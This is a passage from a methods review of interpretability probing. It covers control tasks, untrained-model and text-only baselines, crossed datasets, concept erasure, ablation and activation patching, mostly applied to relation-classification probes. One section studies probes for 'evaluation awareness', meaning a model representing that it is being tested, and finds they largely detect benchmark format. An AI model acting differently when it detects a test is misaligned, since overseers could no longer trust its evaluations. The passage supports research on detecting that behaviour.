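Statistical adjustment takes each relation's precision as given. But a probe learns from its training examples, and the rule it learns may have little to do with what the model represents. Four controls test for this, each by replacing one part of the experiment:

| Control | Replacement | Pass | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control task | random labels instead of the real ones | accuracy falls a lot | accuracy stays high |
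| Untrained model | random weights instead of trained ones | accuracy falls a lot | accuracy hardly changes |
| Text-only classifier | word counts instead of activations | accuracy falls | accuracy stays the same or rises |
| Misaligned probe | training examples that lack the property instead of ones that have it | accuracy falls to near chance | accuracy stays high |

Researchers usually report such controls as averages, which can show whether a probe works at all, but not why it works better for "constellation" than for "spouse". To explain that difference, researchers have to score each control separately on each relation. If a text-only classifier did well and badly on the same relations as the probe, its precision would also correlate with answer-set size, and the correlation could be explained without referring to anything inside the model. Popovič and Färber compared their probes only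 with probes on other parts of the same trained models, so these checks remain to be done.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that read a word's part of speech from ELMo, an early language model. There were 45 possible labels, such as singular noun. For the control task, they gave each distinct word one of the 45 labels at random and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can predict them only by recognising the word and remembering its label. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on the random ones:

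| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe learned arbitrary labels almost as well as real ones, so its high accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo represents grammar. Reducing the probe to 10 hidden units made it much more selective and barely lowered its accuracy on the real labels.

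Selectivity also depends on the activations. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than those on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which would help a probe predict both real and random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe scoring 74.5% on random labels, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. Ranked by selectivity, it would be the worst probe in the comparison, but another test in the same paper suggested the opposite. Low selectivity can therefore mean that the activations identify words clearly rather than that the probe is too powerful.

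*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is also too simple. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same label in the control task, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's label. In some studies, memorising words would not help with the real task. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) rejects control tasks for this reason when probes count the characters in a word.

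Many researchers now use a simpler control, which is to shuffle the labels of the training examples. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), shuffling reduced accuracy on a three-way task to about 33% for all thirteen models, compared with 69% to 91% with the real labels. This control is easy to pass, because shuffled labels contain no pattern that carries over to new examples. A score clearly above chance would mainly indicate a fault in the experiment, such as test data leaking into the training set.

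Shuffling labels doesn't reveal every leak between training and test data. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) probed many activations from each chain of reasoning that a model wrote. They never trained and tested a probe on the same chain, because activations from one chain are strongly correlated. Otherwise, the probe could have scored well by recognising the chain. Shuffling the labels of individual activations would have made that strategy useless, so the control would have missed the leak.

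For relation classification, shuffling the labels would probably lower precision to about 6%, which is chance level for sixteen relations. A closer counterpart to Hewitt and Liang's task would assign a random label to each word that can come just before the object, such as "of" or "and", because Popovič and Färber took the activations from that position. The control would also have to repeat their feature selection with the random labels, because that step can pick features that score well by chance.

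### An untrained model

A network with random weights still turns different words into different activations, so a probe trained on those activations can learn which words go with which label. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from an experiment in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people. Using statistics that were standard at the time, they found spots that seemed to respond to emotional scenes. The paper gives a similar example in which a simple probe on a randomly initialised BERT, an early transformer language model, predicted better than chance whether film reviews were positive or negative.

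The two versions of the model should differ only in the weights under study. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) trains the word embeddings and the output layer in both versions, but the transformer layers are pretrained in one version and random in the other. The gap in accuracy then measures what the pretrained layers contribute.

A small gap in probe accuracy between a trained model and its untrained version may come from the test data instead of the model. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, examined 17 datasets and found that many test items also appeared in the training data. In one part-of-speech dataset, a rule that copied remembered labels was right 97% of the time. When they removed the repeated items from a dataset of short phrases, a linear probe's accuracy fell by 12% for BERT but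 by 25% for its untrained version, so the repeated items had hidden part of the gap. In a relation-classification dataset, copying was right only 3% of the time, and removing the items changed little. Copying should rarely work in FewRel either, because it includes each pair of entities only once per relation.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls passing this kind of test a low bar. Passing shows that training improved the activations, but the improvement could lie entirely in how the model represents single words. More specific comparisons randomise one block of layers or use a partly trained model. For the correlations with precision, it would help to know how the sixteen relations rank in an untrained LLaMA. If "constellation" still came first and "spouse" last, the ranking would depend largely on the sentences and labels.

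### A classifier that reads only the text

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter rule, counting a probe as evidence of information inside the model only if it outperforms both always predicting the most common label and a classifier trained on the text alone. The text classifier uses TF-IDF weights, the word statistics that also underlie lexical similarity.

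*From Encoding to Generation* (2026) shows how much the choice of baseline matters. Its probe identifies which of ten emotions a description expresses:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 10.0% |
| Probe trained on shuffled labels | 10.6% |
| Probe on the initial word embeddings | 54.5% |
| Text-only classifier | 54.6% |
| Probe on layer 11 | 63.6% |

The probe on layer 11 scores 53 points above the shuffled-label baseline but only 9 points above the text-only classifier, so most of its gain over the baseline can be achieved from the words alone.

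A probe may also outperform a text-only classifier on average but not in every category. In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026), probes recognised different operations in a model's written reasoning better overall than text-only classifiers did, for all three models. But the text-only classifiers did slightly better on decomposition, which tends to come with stock phrases. Relations with a standard vocabulary, such as "constellation" or "voice type", could be similar exceptions. They are also among the relations with the highest precision, so an average over all sixteen could hide the cases that matter most.

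*Structured but Silent* (2026) made the test harder by using 220 queries whose surface cues pointed to the wrong answer. The probe got all three labels right for 60% of them, compared with 36% to 39% for three text-only classifiers. One of these classifiers used sentence embeddings, which can recognise similar meanings in different words, so synonyms alone don't explain the probe's lead.

*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) uses a probe that separates a benchmark's suspect questions from comparable new ones to detect whether a model saw the suspect questions during training. It requires both a random-label control and the strongest classifier that can be built from the text alone. This classifier receives word embeddings, character sequences, simple statistics such as length, and a measure of how predictable the text is to another model. An obvious way to combine the results is to subtract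 the classifier's accuracy from the probe's.

Braun found that this subtraction can falsely indicate memorisation. In simulated data without memorisation, where the false-alarm rate should have been 5%, it was 3% when the text-only classifier had 96 features and 99% when it had 1,200. The extra features made the classifier less accurate because it had more weights to learn from the same examples. The subtraction then left a larger remainder, which looked like memorisation. Braun's alternative compares layers with one another, so the baseline cancels out. It worked in simulations, but on real models its correction varied too much to support a conclusion. One result's *p*-value rose from 0.0075 to 0.0745 when Braun included the uncertainty in the correction.

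The same problem would affect a text-only test of Popovič and Färber's probes. A classifier with thousands of word features and only 80 training sentences would be weak, so beating it would prove little. A sensible test would include one text-only classifier trained on the same 80 sentences and another trained on several hundred per relation. The first would give a like-for-like comparison with the probes, and the second would show how well wording alone can identify each relation.

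Even if the probe clearly outperformed both, it could still rely on lexical cues. A language model represents "wife" and "bride" similarly, so a probe that learned one cue could apply it to the other. The model could also represent the relation even if the probe did worse, since its activations could contain both the relation and the cues.

### Deliberately misaligned probes

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, tested how accurately a probe can classify images without learning the intended property, using an image-recognition network and 148 kinds of object. For cars, they trained a normal probe on 50 images with cars and 50 without. They then collected 50 images that the probe wrongly classified as containing a car and trained a second probe with these in place of the car images. They tested both probes on new images with and without cars.

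The normal probes averaged 81% accuracy and the misaligned ones 74%, where guessing would get 50%. The two probes for each object also had similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the directions for "sink" and "toilet". Visualisations suggested that the car probes responded partly to roads and vegetation.

This is good evidence that high accuracy doesn't require examples of the property, but weaker evidence about how much a normal probe relies on the background. The misaligned probe learns from images that the normal probe has already selected, so the two probes will inevitably be somewhat similar. The normal probe may also have selected some of those images because they resemble cars in relevant ways. We therefore can't conclude that 24 of the normal probe's 31 points above chance come from roads and other scenery.

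Researchers could adapt the method to relations. For "spouse", they could collect sentences from FewRel's other 64 relations that the probe misclassifies as "spouse", train a new probe using them as the positive examples, and test it on sentences about actual marriages. If the new probe did nearly as well as the original, the original might have learned only that a sentence is about two people with a close connection.

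### The wording of the prompt

A probe can pass these controls and still depend on the prompt. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) examines a method for measuring whether a model represents that it is being tested. The method separately averages the activations for prompts that announce a test and prompts that suggest ordinary use, then subtracts one average from the other. It scores the resulting direction by how well it separates new examples of the two kinds.

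Noël wrote six versions of each kind of prompt and placed all 36 pairs around identical tasks. Directions from the same pair of wordings but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, compared with 0.37 for directions from different pairs. The choice of wordings also determined whether the score appeared to rise or fall with model size. Across four Qwen2.5 models, it rose for 21 pairs and fell for 15, with correlations from −0.99 to 0.94. Differences between the models accounted for only 0.8% of the variation in scores.

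Another problem was that a classifier using word counts separated the test examples almost perfectly. Noël also randomly reversed the pairs of examples that Archit Manek had used to compute directions in an earlier study. Directions computed from the reversed pairs are meaningless, but they still reached 70% to 116% of Manek's published scores. This is partly because each score is the highest across all layers, so a meaningless direction has many chances to score well.

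Popovič and Färber used one main prompt, with a variant for sentences that mention the object first. Prompt wording is less likely to overturn their results than Noël's, whose four models had average scores that differed by only about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 0.5. In Popovič and Färber's largest model, precision ranges from 40% to 99% across relations, and all four of their models have the same relation at the top and the same four at the bottom. But relations with intermediate precision could change rank under another prompt, and the partial correlations are sensitive to one or two relations. Repeating the experiment with several prompts and using each relation's average precision in the correlations would address this.

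### TokenScore and the lexical test

Popovič and Färber tested directly whether their probes rely on lexical cues. Their HeadScore divides a prediction among attention heads, and their TokenScore divides it among the tokens from which those heads took information. This is possible because each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier tokens and the probe is linear:

TokenScore = sum over features (weight difference × the part of the feature that comes from the token)

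As in HeadScore, the weight difference compares the chosen relation with the others. Suppose there are two features, with weight differences of 2 and −1. If "bridge" contributes 0.6 to the first feature and 0.1 to the second, its TokenScore is 1.2 − 0.1 = 1.1, which counts in favour of the chosen relation. If "river" contributes 0.2 and 0.5, its score is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, which counts slightly against the relation.

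They next gave each token a lexical score for how characteristic it was of a relation, based on TF-IDF weights in the five training prompts for each of the sixteen relations. For every test sentence, they compared the TokenScores with the lexical scores for the relation that the probe had chosen:

| Model | Rank correlation | Share of positive evidence on characteristic tokens | Errors that fit a lexical shortcut |
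|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 1B | 0.115 | 0.491 | 7.7% |
| LLaMA 3B | 0.105 | 0.491 | 5.8% |
| LLaMA 8B | 0.095 | 0.475 | 5.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.099 | 0.490 | 5.9% |

Popovič and Färber count an error as fitting a lexical shortcut if the rank correlation for the sentence is at least 0.30 and at least half of the positive evidence comes from characteristic tokens. From their results, they conclude that lexical cues are not the main influence on the probe.

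The low rank correlations are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because a rank correlation gives weight to every token, including unimportant ones. Suppose that one word in a 60-token prompt is both the most characteristic of the relation and the strongest influence on the probe, and that the other 59 tokens have small scores in unrelated orders. The expected correlation is about 0.05, even if that word decides the prediction. When such a word causes an error, the correlation would therefore usually fall below the threshold of 0.30.

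The share of positive evidence is more informative in such a case, since most of that evidence would fall on the decisive word. But the share needs to be compared with a chance baseline. If half of a prompt's tokens are characteristic of the chosen relation, a probe that ignored lexical cues would still place about half of its positive evidence on them. If only a tenth are, the observed share is nearly five times the chance level. Popovič and Färber could obtain a baseline by repeating the calculation with the lexical scores for a relation the probe did not choose.

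The shortcut measure covers only errors, but lexical cues often lead to the right answer. The probe on the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA was wrong on 28% of test sentences, so the 5.3% of its errors that fit a shortcut are 1.5% of all predictions. The 72% it got right matter more, because the question is whether cues explain the high precision of some relations. Applying the same measure to the correct predictions for each relation would show whether "constellation" depends on cues more than "spouse" does.

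Five training sentences also give an incomplete list of characteristic words, just as they cover few of the phrasings of a varied relation. Using the same sentences for the lexical scores and the probe is reasonable, because the probe can learn cues only from the sentences it was trained on. But the model may represent related words similarly, which would let the probe use cues missing from the list. The list will also contain accidental words, such as a name from one of the five sentences, which lower the correlation.

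Finally, TokenScore, like HeadScore, explains only the probe's decision. Earlier layers may have added information from the preceding words to the position of "bridge" before an attention head takes information from it, so a high score for that position could reflect the whole phrase "crosses the river by a bridge". The model could also rely on a cue at an earlier step that TokenScore does not trace. Only changing the model's activations would show whether its own answer depends on that information.

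The test does support the narrower conclusion that the probe is doing more than matching words from its training prompts, because about half of its positive evidence comes from tokens that are not characteristic of the chosen relation in those prompts. Lexical cues could still explain much of the difference in precision between relations. Scoring text-only classifiers on each relation would be an easy way to check this, though rewriting the sentences without their cue words would test it more directly.

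## Change the input with crossed and matched datasets

The properties that might explain a probe's precision tend to occur together in natural text, as they do in the three family relations. Researchers can separate them by building their own test data.

### Four designs

| Design | What the researcher does | What it removes | What can remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing | includes every combination of two properties equally often | the correlation between those two properties | correlations with a third property |
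| Matching | picks examples that are alike in a chosen property, such as length | differences in that property | differences that nobody thought to match |
| Minimal pair | changes one word or phrase in a text | differences in topic, length and layout | other differences between the two words |
| Invented entities | replaces real names with made-up ones | facts that the model has learned about the entities | what the names suggest, and differences between relations |

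Suppose a researcher suspects that a probe recognises "spouse" by the word "wife". A crossed dataset could have 50 sentences about spouses and 50 about children, with "wife" in half of each group. A probe that chose "spouse" whenever it detected "wife" would be right only half the time.

The dataset doesn't have to be perfectly balanced. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They made two of these properties, such as positive sentiment and science, occur together increasingly often in the training data. The probes' performance stayed about the same up to a correlation of 0.5 and got worse beyond that. If two properties always occur together, a probe has no examples from which to learn the difference.

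Matching removes a confound from the dataset before the analysis, whereas statistical adjustment tries to remove its effect afterwards. Researchers can match only on properties they can measure, but a minimal pair also holds unmeasured ones fixed. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) gives the example of "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". Subtracting one sentence's activations from the other's cancels what they share, including the topic and sentence structure. The difference between stars and planets remains along with the difference between true and false, so researchers need many pairs with different words. According to *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026), Marvin and Linzen introduced minimal pairs as a test for language models in 2018, checking whether a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability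 than an ungrammatical one. BLiMP, a widely used collection from 2020, has 67,000 such pairs.

A minimal pair can also contain an invented entity. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) studied when models decline to answer. In one of their pairs, the questions are who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and who wrote *Starlight Reverie*, a novel that doesn't exist. They subtracted the average activations for answerable questions from those for unanswerable ones, and added the difference to the model's activations. A difference computed from such pairs had a larger effect on how often the model declined than one computed from unrelated datasets. The comparison favours the pairs somewhat, because the test questions were constructed the same way.

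### Separating a test from its format

Several studies have used probes to measure evaluation awareness, which Noël also examined. A model has evaluation awareness if it represents that it is being tested. Researchers usually train these probes on benchmark questions as examples of tests and chat messages as examples of ordinary use. But benchmark questions also have a distinctive format, such as a question followed by four lettered options. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) crossed context with format to find out which of the two such probes detect.

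Devbunova took benchmark questions from three well-known datasets and chat messages from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with chatbots. To fill the two missing combinations, Devbunova had a language model rewrite chat messages as benchmark questions, and used the opening lines of dialogues from a benchmark called MuTual as tests in a casual format. One probe learned only from ordinary benchmark questions and chat messages, and another learned from all four groups. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe called tests, using activations from layer 24 of LLaMA-3.1-8B:

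| Prompts | Context | Format | Trained on two groups | Trained on all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | test | benchmark | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines from MuTual | test | casual | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Chat messages | ordinary use | casual | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Rewritten chat messages | ordinary use | benchmark | 94.5% | 7.2% |

For the probe trained on two groups, changing the format from casual to benchmark raised the share by 98.8 points for tests and 94.5 points for ordinary use, an average of about 97. Changing the context from ordinary use to test raised it by 4.3 points in benchmark format and not at all in casual format, an average of about 2. The probe had therefore learned almost nothing but format. When the probe was trained on all four groups, the average effect was about 96 points for context and 3 for format.

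Devbunova ruled out two simpler explanations for the first probe's errors, prompt length and formal language. The median benchmark question had 248 characters and the median chat message 113, so Devbunova divided the lengths of the benchmark questions into 30 ranges and drew an equal number of chat messages from each range, which left 1,076 prompts of each kind with similar lengths. When the chat messages were rewritten in an academic tone but without a benchmark layout, the probe classified almost none of them as tests.

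Rewriting can introduce new differences, so Devbunova also checked the rewritten messages for leaked answers. The language model had sometimes added answers, for instance by filling in a field marked "Answer:". The probe classified 55% to 70% of the rewritten messages as tests before Devbunova removed these answers, and 94% to 95% afterwards, so the leak had hidden part of the effect of format. This is probably because the probe used activations from the last token, which an added answer would change.

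### A property that the design did not cross

The second probe's success is harder to interpret. Devbunova trained it on 80% of the prompts and scored it on the other 20%, which came from the same four groups. Both groups of ordinary prompts came from ShareGPT, and neither group of tests did. A probe that recognised ShareGPT messages, even after rewriting, could therefore get a nearly perfect score without representing whether a prompt is a test.

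The results for MuTual make this explanation more likely. An opening line without the rest of the dialogue or the question contains little to suggest a test, and Devbunova describes this group as only an approximation, yet the second probe classified every line as a test. Length could also have contributed, because the MuTual lines were shorter than the chat messages. The first probe's 94.5% error rate doesn't have this problem, since changing the format of a chat message doesn't stop it from being one.

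Probes can easily learn to recognise which dataset a prompt came from. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained probes on 18 datasets to separate malicious prompts from harmless ones. The score was the probability that a probe ranks a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. A probe on LLaMA-3.1-8B scored 0.996 when the training and test prompts came from the same datasets. When Fomin left out one dataset at a time and tested the probe on it, the score fell to 0.912. Another classifier could identify a prompt's dataset from the model's activations 96.6% of the time.

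The same test would work for evaluation awareness if each combination of context and format had several sources. The probe in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) comes closer to this. It was trained on 16 pairs of prompts matched in style, length and topic, with one prompt in each pair suggesting a test and the other suggesting ordinary use. Its test data come from four other datasets, so it can't succeed by recognising its training sources. But three of the test datasets are benchmarks and the fourth contains real conversations, so context and format coincide again.

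### Invented entities and relational linearity

A model may answer questions about one relation better than another because it knows more about the entities involved. To remove this difference, Lu, Liu and colleagues created the SyntHal dataset for *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*. For each of 15 relations, it has 200 questions about invented subjects (for example, who runs the company Dalete Systems). The model should decline to answer, so they counted any specific answer as a hallucination.

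Lu and colleagues compared each relation's hallucination rate with its linearity. To measure linearity, they fitted a linear map on some real facts, then calculated how much closer it brought subjects' activations to their objects' activations on other real facts. The four models hallucinated more on the more linear relations, with correlations of 0.58 to 0.84. Lu and colleagues suggest that a linear relation lets a model produce a plausible object even when it has stored no facts about the subject.

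Inventing the subjects makes it very unlikely that a model answers from memory. A search of Wikipedia and Wikidata flagged only 5 of the 3,000 questions, all about superheroes such as "Captain Lake". However, some invented people have more familiar names, such as Emily Brown, than others, such as Busu Bobaka. Lu and colleagues had another language model rate how real, fictional or nonsensical the names seemed, and adjusting for these ratings barely changed the results.

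SyntHal rules out one important confounder of the hallucination rates, but the relations still differ in other ways, most seriously in the number of possible answers. A model can easily guess a constellation for an invented star, but it has no short list of chief executives to choose from. When Lu and colleagues adjusted for the effective number of objects, linearity was no longer a statistically significant predictor of hallucination (*p* = 0.088), although it remained significant with each of five other controls. The measure of linearity also comes from real facts, so the models' knowledge of real subjects could still affect it.

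A researcher could also replace the names in the FewRel sentences for Popovič and Färber's sixteen relations with invented ones and keep the rest of the text. If precision then fell much more for "constellation" than for "spouse", the model's knowledge of particular stars would probably explain part of the difference between the two relations. The test would need a second version with neutral names such as "Item A", because an invented name like "Bolo-03459" still suggests a star.

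### Compare entity pairs within one relation

Connectedness varies between relations and also between pairs of entities within a relation. Comparing pairs within the same relation holds the relation fixed and makes the sentence the unit of analysis, which gives hundreds of observations instead of sixteen.

"Part of" is the best candidate because its connectedness is 1.660. If every pair had either one or two links, about 34% would have one and 66% would have two, or roughly 238 and 462 of the 700 sentences. "Spouse" and "mother" would be poor choices because nearly all of their pairs seem to have two links. The comparison should measure recall, because a sentence about another relation belongs to neither group, even if the probe wrongly labels it "part of". With groups of this size and recall near 40%, the comparison could reliably detect a difference of about 11 percentage points.

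The researcher should divide the pairs with two links by their second link. In some pairs, it is only the reverse statement, "has part(s)", while in others it is a different relation, such as "located in". If different relations overlap in the model's activations and confuse the probe, recall should be lowest for the pairs with a different relation. If Wikidata's reverse statements are just a way of storing facts, having one should not affect recall.

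The two kinds of pair may also differ in other ways. For instance, a province and its country are more likely to have a second relation than a chapter and its book, and they appear in different kinds of sentences. The researcher should therefore match the pairs by entity type and by how well known they are. The comparison is still observational, because the researcher selects pairs rather than setting the number of links.

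Invented people would allow a real intervention. One text could state that two people are married and that one of them plays the cello. Another could state that they are married and run a theatre together. The texts are about the same length, but only the second gives the couple a second relation. This would test whether relations stated in the text interfere with each other, though not whether relations that the model learned in training do.

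### Change the number of objects

To test the effect of answer-set size, a researcher could restrict one relation to 50 objects and then to 5,000, using the same number of sentences each time. "Member of" has enough objects (79,764), but FewRel has only 700 sentences for it, so the researcher would need to collect or write more.

With 5,000 sentences, each of the 50 objects would have to appear 100 times, and only well-known organisations appear that often in Wikipedia. Restricting the relation to them would make the objects more familiar as well as fewer. The researcher could avoid this by writing the sentences from templates and drawing several random sets of 50 objects from the 5,000. The "mother" relation would be unsuitable with real facts, because each mother would need to have 100 children.

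If precision were the same with 50 and 5,000 objects, we could rule out an effect of the number of objects in the test sentences. Answer-set size could still affect precision through training, because the model learned about "member of" from text that mentioned far more than 50 organisations. Testing this requires changing the training data.

If precision fell with 5,000 objects, it would be worth checking whether the sentences had also become more varied. The probe could gain little from repeated objects, because few new sentences would share an object with the training sentences. With five training sentences, the chance of a shared object is about 10% with 50 objects and 0.1% with 5,000.

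### Equalise the wording

Paraphrasing can test whether recurring words explain the high precision of relations such as "constellation". A language model could rewrite sentences about constellations to make their wording more varied, and sentences about spouses to make their wording more uniform. If recurring words are the main explanation, precision should fall for "constellation" and rise for "spouse". The researcher would need to check the new wording with a better measure than median similarity.

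When language models are asked to change one property of a text, they tend to change others too. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, found that when GPT-4o rewrote texts to change their sentiment, it also corrected typing errors. They therefore rewrite each text to change the property, rewrite the result to change it back, and compare the two rewrites. Both have corrected spelling, so only the intended difference should remain.

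Suppose a probe recognises 44% of the original sentences about spouses, 60% after a model makes their wording uniform, and 50% after the model makes it varied again. Comparing the uniform sentences with the originals would put the effect of uniform wording at 16 points. Comparing them with the varied rewrites puts it at 10, so the other 6 points come from the rewriting itself.

The method assumes that the unintended changes are similar in both directions, which might not be true if uniform sentences also come out shorter. It also assumes that these changes have the same effect on the outcome whatever the wording is. This is less plausible when the outcome is a percentage close to 100, where there is little room for improvement, so the probe's numerical score for the correct relation may be a better outcome to measure.

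Some sentences allow a comparison without any rewriting. *Learning to Decouple Relations* includes a sentence about a noblewoman that mentions her father Wilhelm, her brother Maximilian and Wilhelm's wife Maria. The correct label is "spouse" when the annotated entities are Wilhelm and Maria, and "child" when they are Wilhelm and Maximilian. The sentence is the same in both cases, so a classifier that only counts its words can't do better than guessing. A probe could still use the words just before "Maria" or "Maximilian", but it could no longer rely on the sentence containing "wife".

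Adding examples without the target relation is another way to discourage such shortcuts. Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026), in *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, trained probes to identify the colour of one node in artificial diagrams. In early experiments, some probes output whichever colour was present in the part of the image being probed. Yoshida and colleagues solved this by adding an equal number of diagrams without that node, labelled "absent". The equivalent for relations would be sentences that contain "wife" but state no listed relation between the two annotated entities.

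### Swap the competing labels

*Exploring Task Difficulty for Few-Shot Relation Extraction* compared "mother", "child" and "spouse" with other relations, but changed both the relations and the labels they competed with. A crossed version would test "mother" once against the other two family relations and once against "crosses" and "constellation". Both tests would have three labels, so the chance level would be the same. If "mother" became as easy as "constellation" in the second test, the similar labels would explain its low precision. If it remained difficult, something else would have to be the cause, such as the sentences or the model's activations.

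This experiment needs no new text, and Popovič and Färber have already run something very close to it. In their easier task, they drew five of the sixteen relations at random 2,500 times for each model. About 780 of those draws should include "mother", around 410 of them with neither "child" nor "spouse" and the other 370 with at least one. Because the relations were drawn at random, comparing the results for "mother" between these two groups would be a randomised experiment. Popovič and Färber reported only average accuracy for this task, but they published their code, so others could rerun it and record the results for each relation.

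A researcher could use the same data to test whether similar labels produce the original correlations. They could score every relation using only the draws without a similar competitor, then recalculate the correlation between precision and answer-set size. If the correlation almost disappeared, similar labels would account for most of it.

Competing labels and wording could also affect each other, which a factorial experiment can detect by crossing them. Here are invented values for the precision of "mother":

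| Competing labels | Varied wording | Uniform wording |
|---|---|---|
| "child" and "spouse" | 45% | 65% |
| "crosses" and "constellation" | 90% | 92% |

A main effect is the average effect of changing one factor. Replacing the family labels with unrelated ones raises precision by 45 points when the wording is varied and 27 when it is uniform, so the main effect of the labels is 36 points. Making the wording uniform raises precision by 20 points with family labels and 2 with unrelated ones, so the main effect of the wording is 11 points.

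An interaction means that the effect of one factor depends on the other. Here, uniform wording helps 18 points more when the labels are similar, which suggests that it mainly helps the probe tell family relations apart. Part of the interaction could be because precision cannot rise much above 90%. To check this, we can convert each percentage *p* to log-odds, ln(*p* / (100 − *p*)), which stretches the scale near 0 and 100. The interaction remains, as the effect of wording is then 0.82 when the labels are similar and 0.25 otherwise.

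Natural data might contain only two of these four combinations, such as family labels with varied wording and unrelated labels with uniform wording. These two differ by 47 points, and a researcher with only those two numbers couldn't tell how much of the difference comes from the labels and how much from the wording.

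## Change the activations

Changing the text can reveal what makes a relation hard for a probe, but not whether the model uses what the probe reads. Researchers test this by changing activations while the model is running, mainly with three methods:

| Method | What the researcher does | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure | removes a concept that a linear probe can read | Does the output depend on the concept? |
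| Ablation | switches off a component, such as an attention head | Does the model need the component? |
| Patching | copies activations from one run into another | Are these activations enough to change the answer? |

### Erase a concept

The simplest kind of erasure removes one direction from the activations *h*, using the weights *w* of a trained probe:

erased activations = *h* − (*h* · *w*) / (*w* · *w*) × *w*

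In the earlier two-dimensional example, the model represents "married" by (0.6, 0.8) and "work together" by (1, 0), so its activations for a married couple who work together are (1.6, 0.8). The probe for marriage has weights (0, 1.25).

1. *h* · *w* = 0.8 × 1.25 = 1, which is the probe's reading.
2. *w* · *w* = 1.5625, and 1 / 1.5625 = 0.64.
3. 0.64 × (0, 1.25) = (0, 0.8), which is the part to remove.
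4. (1.6, 0.8) − (0, 0.8) = (1.6, 0).

The marriage probe now reads 0, but a probe for working together, with weights (1, −0.75), has risen from 1 to 1.6. Because the two directions overlap, erasing marriage also changed the other concept.

In a real model, a new probe can often find the erased concept along another direction. Barez and colleagues describe a 2020 method, iterative nullspace projection, that trains a probe, removes its direction and repeats. Elazar and colleagues used it in 2021 for the part-of-speech experiments described earlier and called the approach amnesic probing.

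*LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) replaced the repetition with a single calculation. It finds the smallest change to the activations that stops any linear probe from predicting the concept better than a constant guess. It does this by giving examples with and without the concept the same average activations. If all four combinations of marriage and working together are equally common, LEACE turns both (1.6, 0.8) and (1, 0) into (1.3, 0.4). A probe can then no longer tell married colleagues from unmarried ones, but the reading for working together is still 1 for both.

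If erasing a concept changes the output much more than removing random directions does, the model probably uses the concept. An unchanged output is harder to interpret. Barez and colleagues point out that the model may have a redundant copy of the information or reach the same answer in another way. It may also use a nonlinear encoding of the concept that linear erasure leaves intact.

### Ablate a component

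Each attention head adds its contribution to the residual stream, so a researcher can subtract it. Suppose a token's state is (2, 1) and one head contributed (0.5, −1) of it. Zero ablation removes the contribution and leaves (1.5, 2). Mean ablation replaces it with the head's average contribution over many texts. If that average is (0.4, −0.6), the state becomes (1.9, 1.4). Mean ablation usually disturbs the model less, because later layers normally receive something close to the average.

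Barez and colleagues recommend comparing the damage from an ablation with the damage from ablating random components of the same size. They also recommend measuring the effect on other tasks, since we learn little about relations from a head that matters for every task.

Ablation could test whether the model depends on the same heads as Popovič and Färber's probe. A researcher could ablate the heads with the largest HeadScores for "constellation" and, separately, the same number of random heads. If the model named the right constellation equally often in both cases, it would not depend on those high-scoring heads. Other heads might still compensate for the ablated ones, so ablating several groups together would be a sensible next step.

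### Patch activations from one run into another

Causal tracing, an early form of patching, uses three runs. Researchers first used it to study subjects, and *Relation Also Knows* (2024) applied it to relations in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama-2. With "Miles Davis plays the" as the prompt, the steps would be:

1. In the clean run, record the activations and the probability of "trumpet".
2. In the corrupted run, add random noise to the embeddings of "plays the" and record the new probability.
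3. In the restored run, keep the noise but copy the clean activations into one place, such as one token at one layer.

The result is the share of the lost probability that the copied activations restore:

recovery = (restored − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

If the probabilities are 80% in the clean run, 10% in the corrupted run and 45% in the patched run, recovery is (45 − 10)/(80 − 10), or 50%. The ratio is unreliable when the clean and corrupted results are close, because the denominator is then nearly zero.

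Researchers can also patch between two ordinary prompts, which avoids the noise. To test a probe, they copy only the part of the activations along its direction:

patched activations = *h*₂ + ((*h*₁ − *h*₂) · *w*) / (*w* · *w*) × *w*

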